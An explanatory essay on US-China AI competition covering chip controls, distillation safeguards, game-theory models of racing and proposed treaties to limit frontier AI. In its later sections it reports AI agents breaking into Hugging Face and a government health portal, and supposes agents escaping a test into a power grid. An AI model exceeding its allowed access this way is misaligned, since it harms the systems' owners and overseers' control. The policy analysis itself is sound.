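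Smuggling adds to the supply. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The US government and news reports also allege that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centers abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. This was legal as of May, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. ChinaTalk thinks this access may soon end. Anthropic also worries about chips that the US government licenses for sale to China, which stricter enforcement would not stop. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten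 the rules.

The controls on copying are newer. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is valuable training material, and try to detect customers who harvest answers in bulk. According to ChinaTalk, early evidence from Anthropic suggests its measures have cut this harvesting by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent.

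These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding the model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming ability, the skill that matters most for automated AI research, because customers have to see the code and commands it issues. A Chinese lab can train on those, run the code to check that it works, and add its own reinforcement learning.

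Theft of a model's weights would be worse than any of this, because a thief with enough chips to run the model would immediately erase the lead in it. Amodei's law would therefore have testers attack the companies' defenses. Anthropic gave the security of its next model's weights as one reason for delaying training, and Diario TI reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That is evidence of effort, but it also suggests that even a company that takes the threat seriously had a lot to fix.

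### How much time could a wider lead buy?

IFP estimated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself give American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch AI measured. The estimate is rough because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps.

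Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so a compute advantage is best measured in doublings. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings. If that gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. By this rule, 12 months would require about 13 times China's compute, and 24 months about 170 times, assuming no distillation. A 12-month lead is therefore plausible with the chips each side already has, but a 24-month lead would require a drastic cut in China's supply or some other advantage, such as AI research that speeds itself up.

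By the same rule, Larsen and Dean's cut in capabilities compute, from 64 percent of a company's total to 19 percent, would shorten the lead by five to six months, because it amounts to a little under two doublings. That is most of today's lead but less than half of a 13-month one. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that restricting American labs' compute would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

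Stopping distillation would widen America's lead but also make China's progress less dependent on America's, so it may not allow a longer total delay. By the last section's formula, a seven-month lead over a half-dependent follower (σ = 0.5) allows a total delay of 14 months, while a 13-month lead over an independent follower allows 13. Chip controls do not have this drawback because they slow the follower's own work.

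### Could the strategy backfire?

One objection is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which Washington could not then restrict. Anthropic replies that Beijing began investing heavily in chips years before the controls. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. Huawei's shrinking share relative to Nvidia supports Anthropic's argument for the next year or two. But the share could shrink simply because Nvidia is growing so fast, and it is weak evidence about the 2030s. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

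The controls may also make it harder to persuade Beijing that American safety proposals are sincere. Chinese state media read Amodei's September essay as a plan to hold China down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might race harder or try to sabotage American projects. Sinha cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. By his account, the laggard stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. He complains that Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and only one sentence about sharing information on AI accidents with Beijing. The United States can keep the controls and still share safety information,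 though. IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on automated research and prepare ways to verify them.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody may choose to use the lead to be more cautious. Amodei concedes that being ahead lets a company set an example but also "accelerates the field". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he puts American models at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most periods, and the American labs only a few months apart. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose its position to OpenAI or Google before the United States lost its lead over China. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. Only a law could make all the American labs slow down together, and President Trump rejected Amodei's call. Alberto's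 *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Without such a law, chip controls would lengthen the American lead but would not slow the American labs down.

Even with the law, Chinese labs would keep working as fast as their chips allowed. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the dangers are as large as Amodei thinks, governance must extend beyond the coalition. The strategy delays a dangerous Chinese system but does not prevent it, so the democracies would eventually need an agreement with China or a technical solution to the safety problem.

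The controls could make that agreement easier to check. Inspectors would have fewer chips to find in China, and a country that never acquires a large stock hardly needs inspecting. As long as a few allied countries make nearly all the advanced chips, their governments can also record where new ones go. Smuggling makes those records less complete, because smuggled chips are missing from the start and their owners have a strong reason to hide them. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but that offer will lose value as Chinese chip factories improve.

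## Would the United States and China agree to slow down together?

The United States and China would agree to slow down together only if each expected a joint slowdown to serve it better than a race. That depends on how much each wants to win, how badly it thinks AI could go wrong, and what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, helps to work out how much fear of AI or how much inspection an agreement would need. The evidence for what the two governments want is their public statements and the results of three summits in 2026.

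### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Countries may face the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Promises do not help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own. They need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

The stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits while the other chases hares catches nothing, so each does best by doing what they expect the other to do. Both waiting and both chasing hares are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can gain by changing only their own choice. Both hunters are better off if they wait, and reassurance may be enough to get them to do so.

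In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the usual case for racing, which they describe as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that supporters of racing overrate the benefits of winning and underrate the dangers, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If they are right, racing is not in a country's own interest. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on the size of the payoffs.

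### An illustrative game

The following game is only an illustration with made-up numbers. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 60. A catastrophe is worth −C to each country, whichever one caused it. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If only one races, the chance is 20 percent, and otherwise the racer wins.

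When both race, each country can expect a payoff of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3C, or 35 − 0.3C. A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2C, or 80 − 0.2C. Its rival can expect −0.2C, since it shares the risk but never wins.

If the rival holds back, racing yields 80 − 0.2C and joint restraint yields 60, so racing is better only if C is below 100. If the rival races, racing yields 35 − 0.3C and holding back yields −0.2C, so racing is better as long as C is below 350.

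| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both race | Country races alone | Country holds back alone | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 70 | −10 | 60 |
| 200 | −25 | 40 | −40 | 60 |
| 400 | −85 | 0 | −80 | 60 |

When C is below 100, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 100 and 350, it is a stag hunt with two equilibria, in which either both countries race or both hold back. Above 350, each country does better by holding back even if the other races.

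In the middle range, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above (350 − C) / (150 + C). The more each government fears a catastrophe, the less sure it needs to be that the other will hold back. The threshold is 85 percent at C = 120, 43 percent at C = 200, and 11 percent at C = 300.

But both governments have to share this fear for them to slow down together. If one government puts C at 50, it will race whatever the other does. A rival that puts C at 200 then does better by racing too, even though it would gladly have held back if the first government had.

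Inspection can deter cheating even when neither country fears catastrophe enough to hold back otherwise. If C = 50, both countries would normally race. Suppose they instead sign an agreement that collapses into an open race if either catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 70 if it goes undetected and 20 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is q, cheating is worth 70 − 50q on average, which is less than the 60 from keeping the agreement once q is more than 20 percent. Even two governments that ignored catastrophe completely (C = 0) would stop cheating once the chance of detection passed 44 percent.

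These thresholds assume that cheating is detected before it produces a head start, and that the race is even. If the United States would win 80 percent of the open races that did not end in catastrophe, then at C = 50 the collapse of the agreement would leave it with 41 instead of 20, and it would gain by cheating unless the chance of detection was above 34 percent. For China, the threshold would fall to 14 percent. A leader has less to lose from a return to racing, so its rival needs better inspections to hold it to an agreement.

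### What the research models add

Real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ (mu) and picks a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

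Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

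With two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, the chance drops to zero. In this model, better relations between Washington and Beijing would reduce the danger even if they never signed an agreement.

Knowing more about the rival increases the risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. In the model, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent for two bitter enemies, and from zero to 42 percent for two half-hearted ones. The United States and China are closer to this case, because both can already see from public tests roughly how far apart they are. The result seems a good reason for their talks to cover accidents and safety methods before they cover recent breakthroughs. It is not a reason to oppose inspection,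 because inspectors would check whether a rival had kept its promise, and the model contains no promises.

The model that Sinha cited against Amodei's plan comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In the model, two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. There is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. C is now a multiple of the value of a safe win. The model also includes the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the states and the uncertainty about the technology.

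For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below the first threshold, pause above the second, and are in a stag hunt in between. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the contest. If instead the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

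A wide gap gives the two sides different incentives to pause. If the leader would win nine times in ten at equal effort, it should pause regardless of what its rival does once C reaches about 1, because it would still win two times in three even if the rival kept racing. The follower should keep racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.7. This result partly supports Amodei's argument that a long lead would let the United States be more careful, but it also implies that such a lead would make China less willing to slow down too.

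All these figures are optimistic for a real pause, because a state that pauses in the model can still win. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to careful development than to stopping. The model also assumes that both states would lose equally from a catastrophe and that they choose only once. Roussel and colleagues list both simplifications among the model's limits, and note that governments also have shorter-term goals at home, such as winning the next election.

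*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic, concluding that the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. To see how that can happen, suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe in the illustrative game is 30 percent whether one country races or both do. If the rival races, holding back yields −0.3C and racing yields 35 − 0.3C, so racing is better by 35 regardless of the size of C. Fear of catastrophe makes a country hold back only if its own restraint lowers the risk or if it believes its rival will hold back too.

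### Is China racing?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China fits the prisoner's dilemma, which assumes that both countries want to win. They see no sign of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China's public statements or actions suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance almost entirely to American companies and officials. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China.

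The Chinese government is secretive, so its public behavior is limited evidence of its aims, and some Chinese companies do have large ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to artificial superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, according to an American Enterprise Institute argument that Roussel and colleagues reproduce. But this is Alibaba's plan rather than the government's, and Chan's testimony to Congress likewise described Beijing as more interested in spreading AI through the economy.

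Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race, including that the United States might lose it and that it might lead to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength and go into a crisis expecting to win. A state that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might also attack before the balance of power shifted. They think a deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centers is unlikely while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction, but more likely once runaway self-improvement is plainly under way. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories, which could already lead to war.

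The third danger is that people lose control of AI. A race leaves less time to solve alignment, draws money away from safety research, and encourages secrecy, which makes mistakes harder to correct. Earlier arms races carried the risk of defeat or war, but in this one the winner could also be destroyed by the AI it built. For this reason, C might be far larger than in those races, and it is the same for both sides.

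If China is not yet racing, the United States has more to gain from reassuring it than a prisoner's dilemma would suggest. Acting as if the race had begun could also provoke China into racing. However, Rendall and colleagues are not confident that limits on capability would last, because they expect better algorithms to eventually make dangerous systems possible on widely available hardware.

### What Washington wants

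President Trump wants the United States to win, and he has accepted guardrails only in general terms. On November 19, 2026, he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. In the same speech, which The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quoted at length, he called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful handling.

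After meeting Xi Jinping the same day, Trump said they both thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he answered that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

At the White House on November 20, Trump said that the two countries could build safeguards together, but repeated his earlier line that whoever wins AI wins. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, added that he would keep restricting exports of advanced chips but might sell older ones. He conceded that China would develop its own chips if America refused to supply them.

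Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chosen to lead the US side of the AI talks, said in a November 10 speech that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but said they should have no illusions about their differences. He presented the talks as a way to manage risk while competing, and the agenda he gave did not include slowing down.

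At home, the administration has preferred promises from companies to binding rules. On September 29, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could be useful in a later agreement with China, but this accord sets no limit on the pace of AI development for an auditor to check.

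### What Beijing wants

China officially supports both developing AI and governing it. On May 19, after Trump's visit to Beijing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He also announced that the two presidents had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced the talks, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed them in interviews.

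Xi has said more about controlling AI than about slowing it down. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, he had called for open-source AI and help for developing countries. The Daily Jagran quoted him as saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

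Those aims could conflict with a slowdown. A government that wants to spread AI to poorer countries may see a limit on new models as a way to preserve the American lead, and a limit on open models would restrict one of the main things it offers those countries. But some of the practical uses Beijing wants most do not need a stronger frontier model, so a limit on frontier training might hurt China less than a limit on ordinary use.

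Chinese experts disagree about how far to trust the United States. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), argues that the two leading AI powers should work together on development and governance. The commentators Asia Times (2026) surveyed before the September summit were much more suspicious. They thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage, and they expected tighter controls to follow.

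Analysts at Fudan University note that while Washington was preparing for the May meeting, the White House issued a memorandum accusing mainly Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and that pressure in Congress for tighter chip controls has not eased. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, offered a calmer reading in Global Times. He thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, and he cited cooperation against fentanyl as evidence that the two countries can deal with a shared problem despite their rivalry.

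Cui's description fits Bessent's speech well. It also explains why Beijing might accept talks about accidents but resist a limit on development. The talks would not put China at a disadvantage, whereas a freeze at today's levels would keep it behind for as long as the freeze lasted.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At the May summit, the United States and China decided to hold talks on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) identified one shared worry, that terrorists or criminal gangs would misuse AI. Preventing such misuse is easier to agree on than a slowdown, because neither government has to give up anything it wants for itself.

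In September, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The continuing talks became the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was due to meet by November. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that it covers the technology's risks and benefits.

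Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that before an incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and to assign technical staff. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. Chan suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

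Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. If an incident affected the command of nuclear weapons, she said, both leaders should hear about it quickly. The channel would be most valuable when a government could not tell an accident from an attack. A country that found foreign AI agents in its power grid would want to hear within hours if they had escaped from a test, and would need some reason to believe that explanation.

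The November exchange in Shenzhen added an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In Xinhua's more general version, Xi said that AI should remain under human control.

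The word "major" in the understanding could exclude many drone strikes and cyberattacks, and a human who has only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still taking part in the decision. Each side would also find it hard to tell whether a person had made the other's decision. It is unclear how far the two governments got in exchanging testing methods, which Bessent had expected them to do. On the day of the meeting, Veja reported that the details of the incident channel had not yet been settled.

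These agreements do not limit the development of AI. A company in either country could train a model ten times larger, or hand its research over to AI, without breaking any of them. They also include no inspections, so neither side has gained a way to verify what the other is doing, and the chance of detection in the illustrative game does not change. The talks might change each side's confidence in the other, and also its estimate of C if officials hear about serious accidents from the people who investigated them. That would help if the countries are in a stag hunt, but it would do little if both still see a prisoner's dilemma.

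### Could fear of losing control change their minds?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Agreement is especially hard when both countries expect to win. If each thought it would win 80 percent of open races, both would need the higher detection threshold of 34 percent, even though they could not both be right. McGuire still sees some value in the dialogue as a way to understand the risks and build confidence.

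His colleague Goldstein (2026) is blunter about Beijing in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. He believes that China is determined to erase America's advantage in compute and that it has shown interest in safeguards largely to weaken America's lead. He criticizes Anthropic's June call for a coordinated pause because it never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause is unachievable without China. Still, he concludes that AI capable of improving itself could make a collective effort necessary, even if the effort has little chance of success.

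Goldstein's explanation of China's motives is plausible, but a government can want to slow its rival and also fear an accident. American officials have mixed motives too. An agreement can work without either side being sincere about safety, as long as each prefers the agreed limits to an open race and can catch the other cheating.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think governments are starting to take the harm from losing control more seriously. They cite open letters from leading researchers, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023. But most of this evidence concerns Western opinion, and much of it predates Trump's return to office, so it only weakly supports the claim that Washington and Beijing now both put C above the threshold.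 Xi's repeated references to human control are more relevant, though he has not said what he would give up to secure it.

The events of 2026 were a modest test of whether a shock can move the two governments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By September, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The leaders responded with an incident channel and more talks. This was some movement, since Quartz (2026) had described the planned September talks as the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. But two months later Trump was still promising to block anything that would stifle AI.

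A larger accident might bring the two governments closer to an agreement, especially if it harmed both countries and investigators could quickly establish the cause. But if each government blamed the other, or if the accident revealed that one side's AI was far more powerful than its rival had thought, a frightened government might race harder or consider an attack. This is a reason to have the channel working and the technical groundwork for inspections ready beforehand, because officials would have little time to develop either during a crisis.

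Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home. Rendall and colleagues would add joint safety research and free sharing of alignment methods. No state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share these methods. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared technology that prevents the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. These steps would not require either country to inspect the other first, but each would still set its own pace of AI development.

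## What terms have been proposed for an agreement?

Researchers outside government have drafted several proposals to limit AI development, though neither the US nor the Chinese government has made one. The strictest proposal would halt progress in general-purpose AI until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades. The mildest would only have governments prepare for a limit they might never impose.

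### Why the objective decides the terms

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that governments could agree to the same limit for different reasons. They might fear engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, the failure of military deterrence or losing control of AI. But each fear suggests a different limit and a different time to lift it.

A government worried mainly about terrorists could accept stronger models as long as companies guarded them well, and it would want to loosen the limits once defenses against engineered viruses were good enough. A government worried about losing control of AI would want to stop those same models, however well companies guarded them, until alignment had progressed. The shared worry behind the May 2026 talks was misuse by terrorists and criminals, so an agreement based on it might not limit frontier training.

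Finke also expects governments that fear AI about as much as nuclear war to accept more intrusive terms, as many did when they let inspectors into their nuclear facilities. Governments that expect large benefits from AI will care more about measuring the danger accurately, because they lose more from every unnecessary year under the limits.

### A halt until superintelligence is safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, has written the most restrictive detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Its members would promise not to build superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how large a training run would produce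 such a system, so the treaty sets low limits on the size of training runs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for post-training | Banned |
| Above 10^22 FLOP, up to those limits | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

The main limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which are free to download, but the lower limit on post-training would stop anyone from greatly improving them.

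Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would submit its code, data and an estimate of the run's FLOP to the treaty's technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list, and the technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A data center with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 in under three hours.

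A strict limit leaves room for algorithms to improve. The same 16 chips would take about 200 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a single H100 could do what 16 do today after about two and a half years. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth by itself.

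The draft therefore restricts research as well, in four areas:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- training that developers could spread across unmonitored sites or design to evade the FLOP limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

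Companies could still run existing models and develop AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or driving cars. The technical body could exempt safe projects even from the 10^24 limit. Chip factories could keep operating under supervision, although the United States and China could jointly cap their yearly output. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

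Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty. They outline a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then adds advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles one of those early steps.

### A pause with a planned restart

Plan A is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

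Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out the main dates. The two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* says countries would carry out a pause by declaring their compute, stopping new training runs and letting inspectors confirm that the chips were only running existing models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, 98.5 percent of chips are in sites open to audit.

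The planned restart is the main difference from MIRI's draft. The summary gives two reasons for rejecting a permanent pause. Such a pause would probably collapse within years or decades, possibly when relations between the countries were worse, and the race would then resume. A longer pause would also give a secret project more time to succeed.

Scher and colleagues reply that even five years might not be enough to solve alignment, although it could reduce the risk substantially. They also doubt that AI systems could safely speed up the work, because people would first have to trust those systems or find a way to get useful research from untrusted ones. The disagreement is therefore about whether a pause would last long enough to solve alignment. Nobody can estimate well how long a pause would last or how long alignment would take, so a fixed restart date is hard to defend unless governments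 could postpone it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor chip use but has no procedures for making decisions. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether it was safe to restart in 2040. MIRI's draft does require American and Chinese consent for major changes, but this would let either country block them.

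### Limits on automated research alone

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an international convention on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he and Fin Moorhouse predict that without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". If they are right, governments would have to deal with many new technologies at once, and limiting the size of models would address only part of the problem.

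A narrower agreement could restrict only the automated research that might cause such an explosion and leave ordinary AI development alone. IFP's version of pacing comes closest, since it would take effect only if a company crossed a threshold for dangerous automated research. IFP argues that specific thresholds could help people agree even if they disagree about the danger. Someone who doubts that AI could improve itself explosively should not mind a rule that applies only if that starts to happen.

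Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could detect the training of a new model much more easily than they could tell whether an existing model was doing forbidden research. Their draft mostly avoids the problem by stopping progress before models can do much research. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to matter. That assumption is weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty signed today might also have to restrict how companies use their finished models.

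### Preparing without slowing anyone down

IFP makes 23 recommendations that would give governments the option to impose a limit, but does not ask them to impose one yet. Congress would require companies to report on how they manage the risks of automated research, and would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI and industry would develop verification equipment together and build a data center whose activities inspectors could fully check. Intelligence agencies would work on ways to monitor another country's compute without its help.

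These measures should be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. IFP also wants to avoid putting more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. It worries that if governments are unprepared when an accident happens, they will resort to cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centers. But preparation alone does not slow AI development, and a dangerous system could arrive before governments agree to use the tools.

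| Proposal | What it limits | Threshold | Duration | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training, large chip clusters and AI research | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training; 16 H100s | Until superintelligence is safe | Existing models, small training runs, specialized AI |
| Plan A | Frontier development | Level of top human experts | 2035 to 2040 | Existing models and safety research |
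| Limit on automated research | The most dangerous automated research | Still to be set | Until safety work catches up | Other AI research and wider use of AI |
| Preparation only | Nothing yet | None | None | Everything |

### Should the limit be on compute or on capability?

A limit on compute is easy to state, and a developer can tell before a run starts whether the run will comply. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, then after a little over four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP now. To keep capabilities from rising, governments would have to lower the limit every year or slow algorithmic research too.

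Post-training is another gap. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP addresses it, but negotiators would have to decide whether to count several smaller runs on the same model together. Inference is harder to cover because a model's performance can improve without further training. Models often give better answers when they spend more compute on each problem, and users sometimes discover instructions that make an old model perform much better.

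A limit on capability would address the concern more directly, because it would apply however the developer produced the ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. By the time a test showed that a model was over the limit, the model would already exist, and someone could steal it or run it in secret.

The tests are also unreliable. Rendall and colleagues call measurements of AI capability imprecise and often very inaccurate. In CAISI's assessment, for example, GLM-5.2 scored much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public programming test than on a private one. Under a treaty, American and Chinese officials would have to accept the same test, and each side would have a reason to prefer one that rated its own models harmless.

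Governments could also limit risk directly. Gan describes a system in which outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's work and the government sets a maximum. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project supposes that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Those numbers are the group's judgments, and no one has tested such a system. A risk limit could take account of post-training, inference and security at once, but the assessors would need to know even more than they would to test capability.

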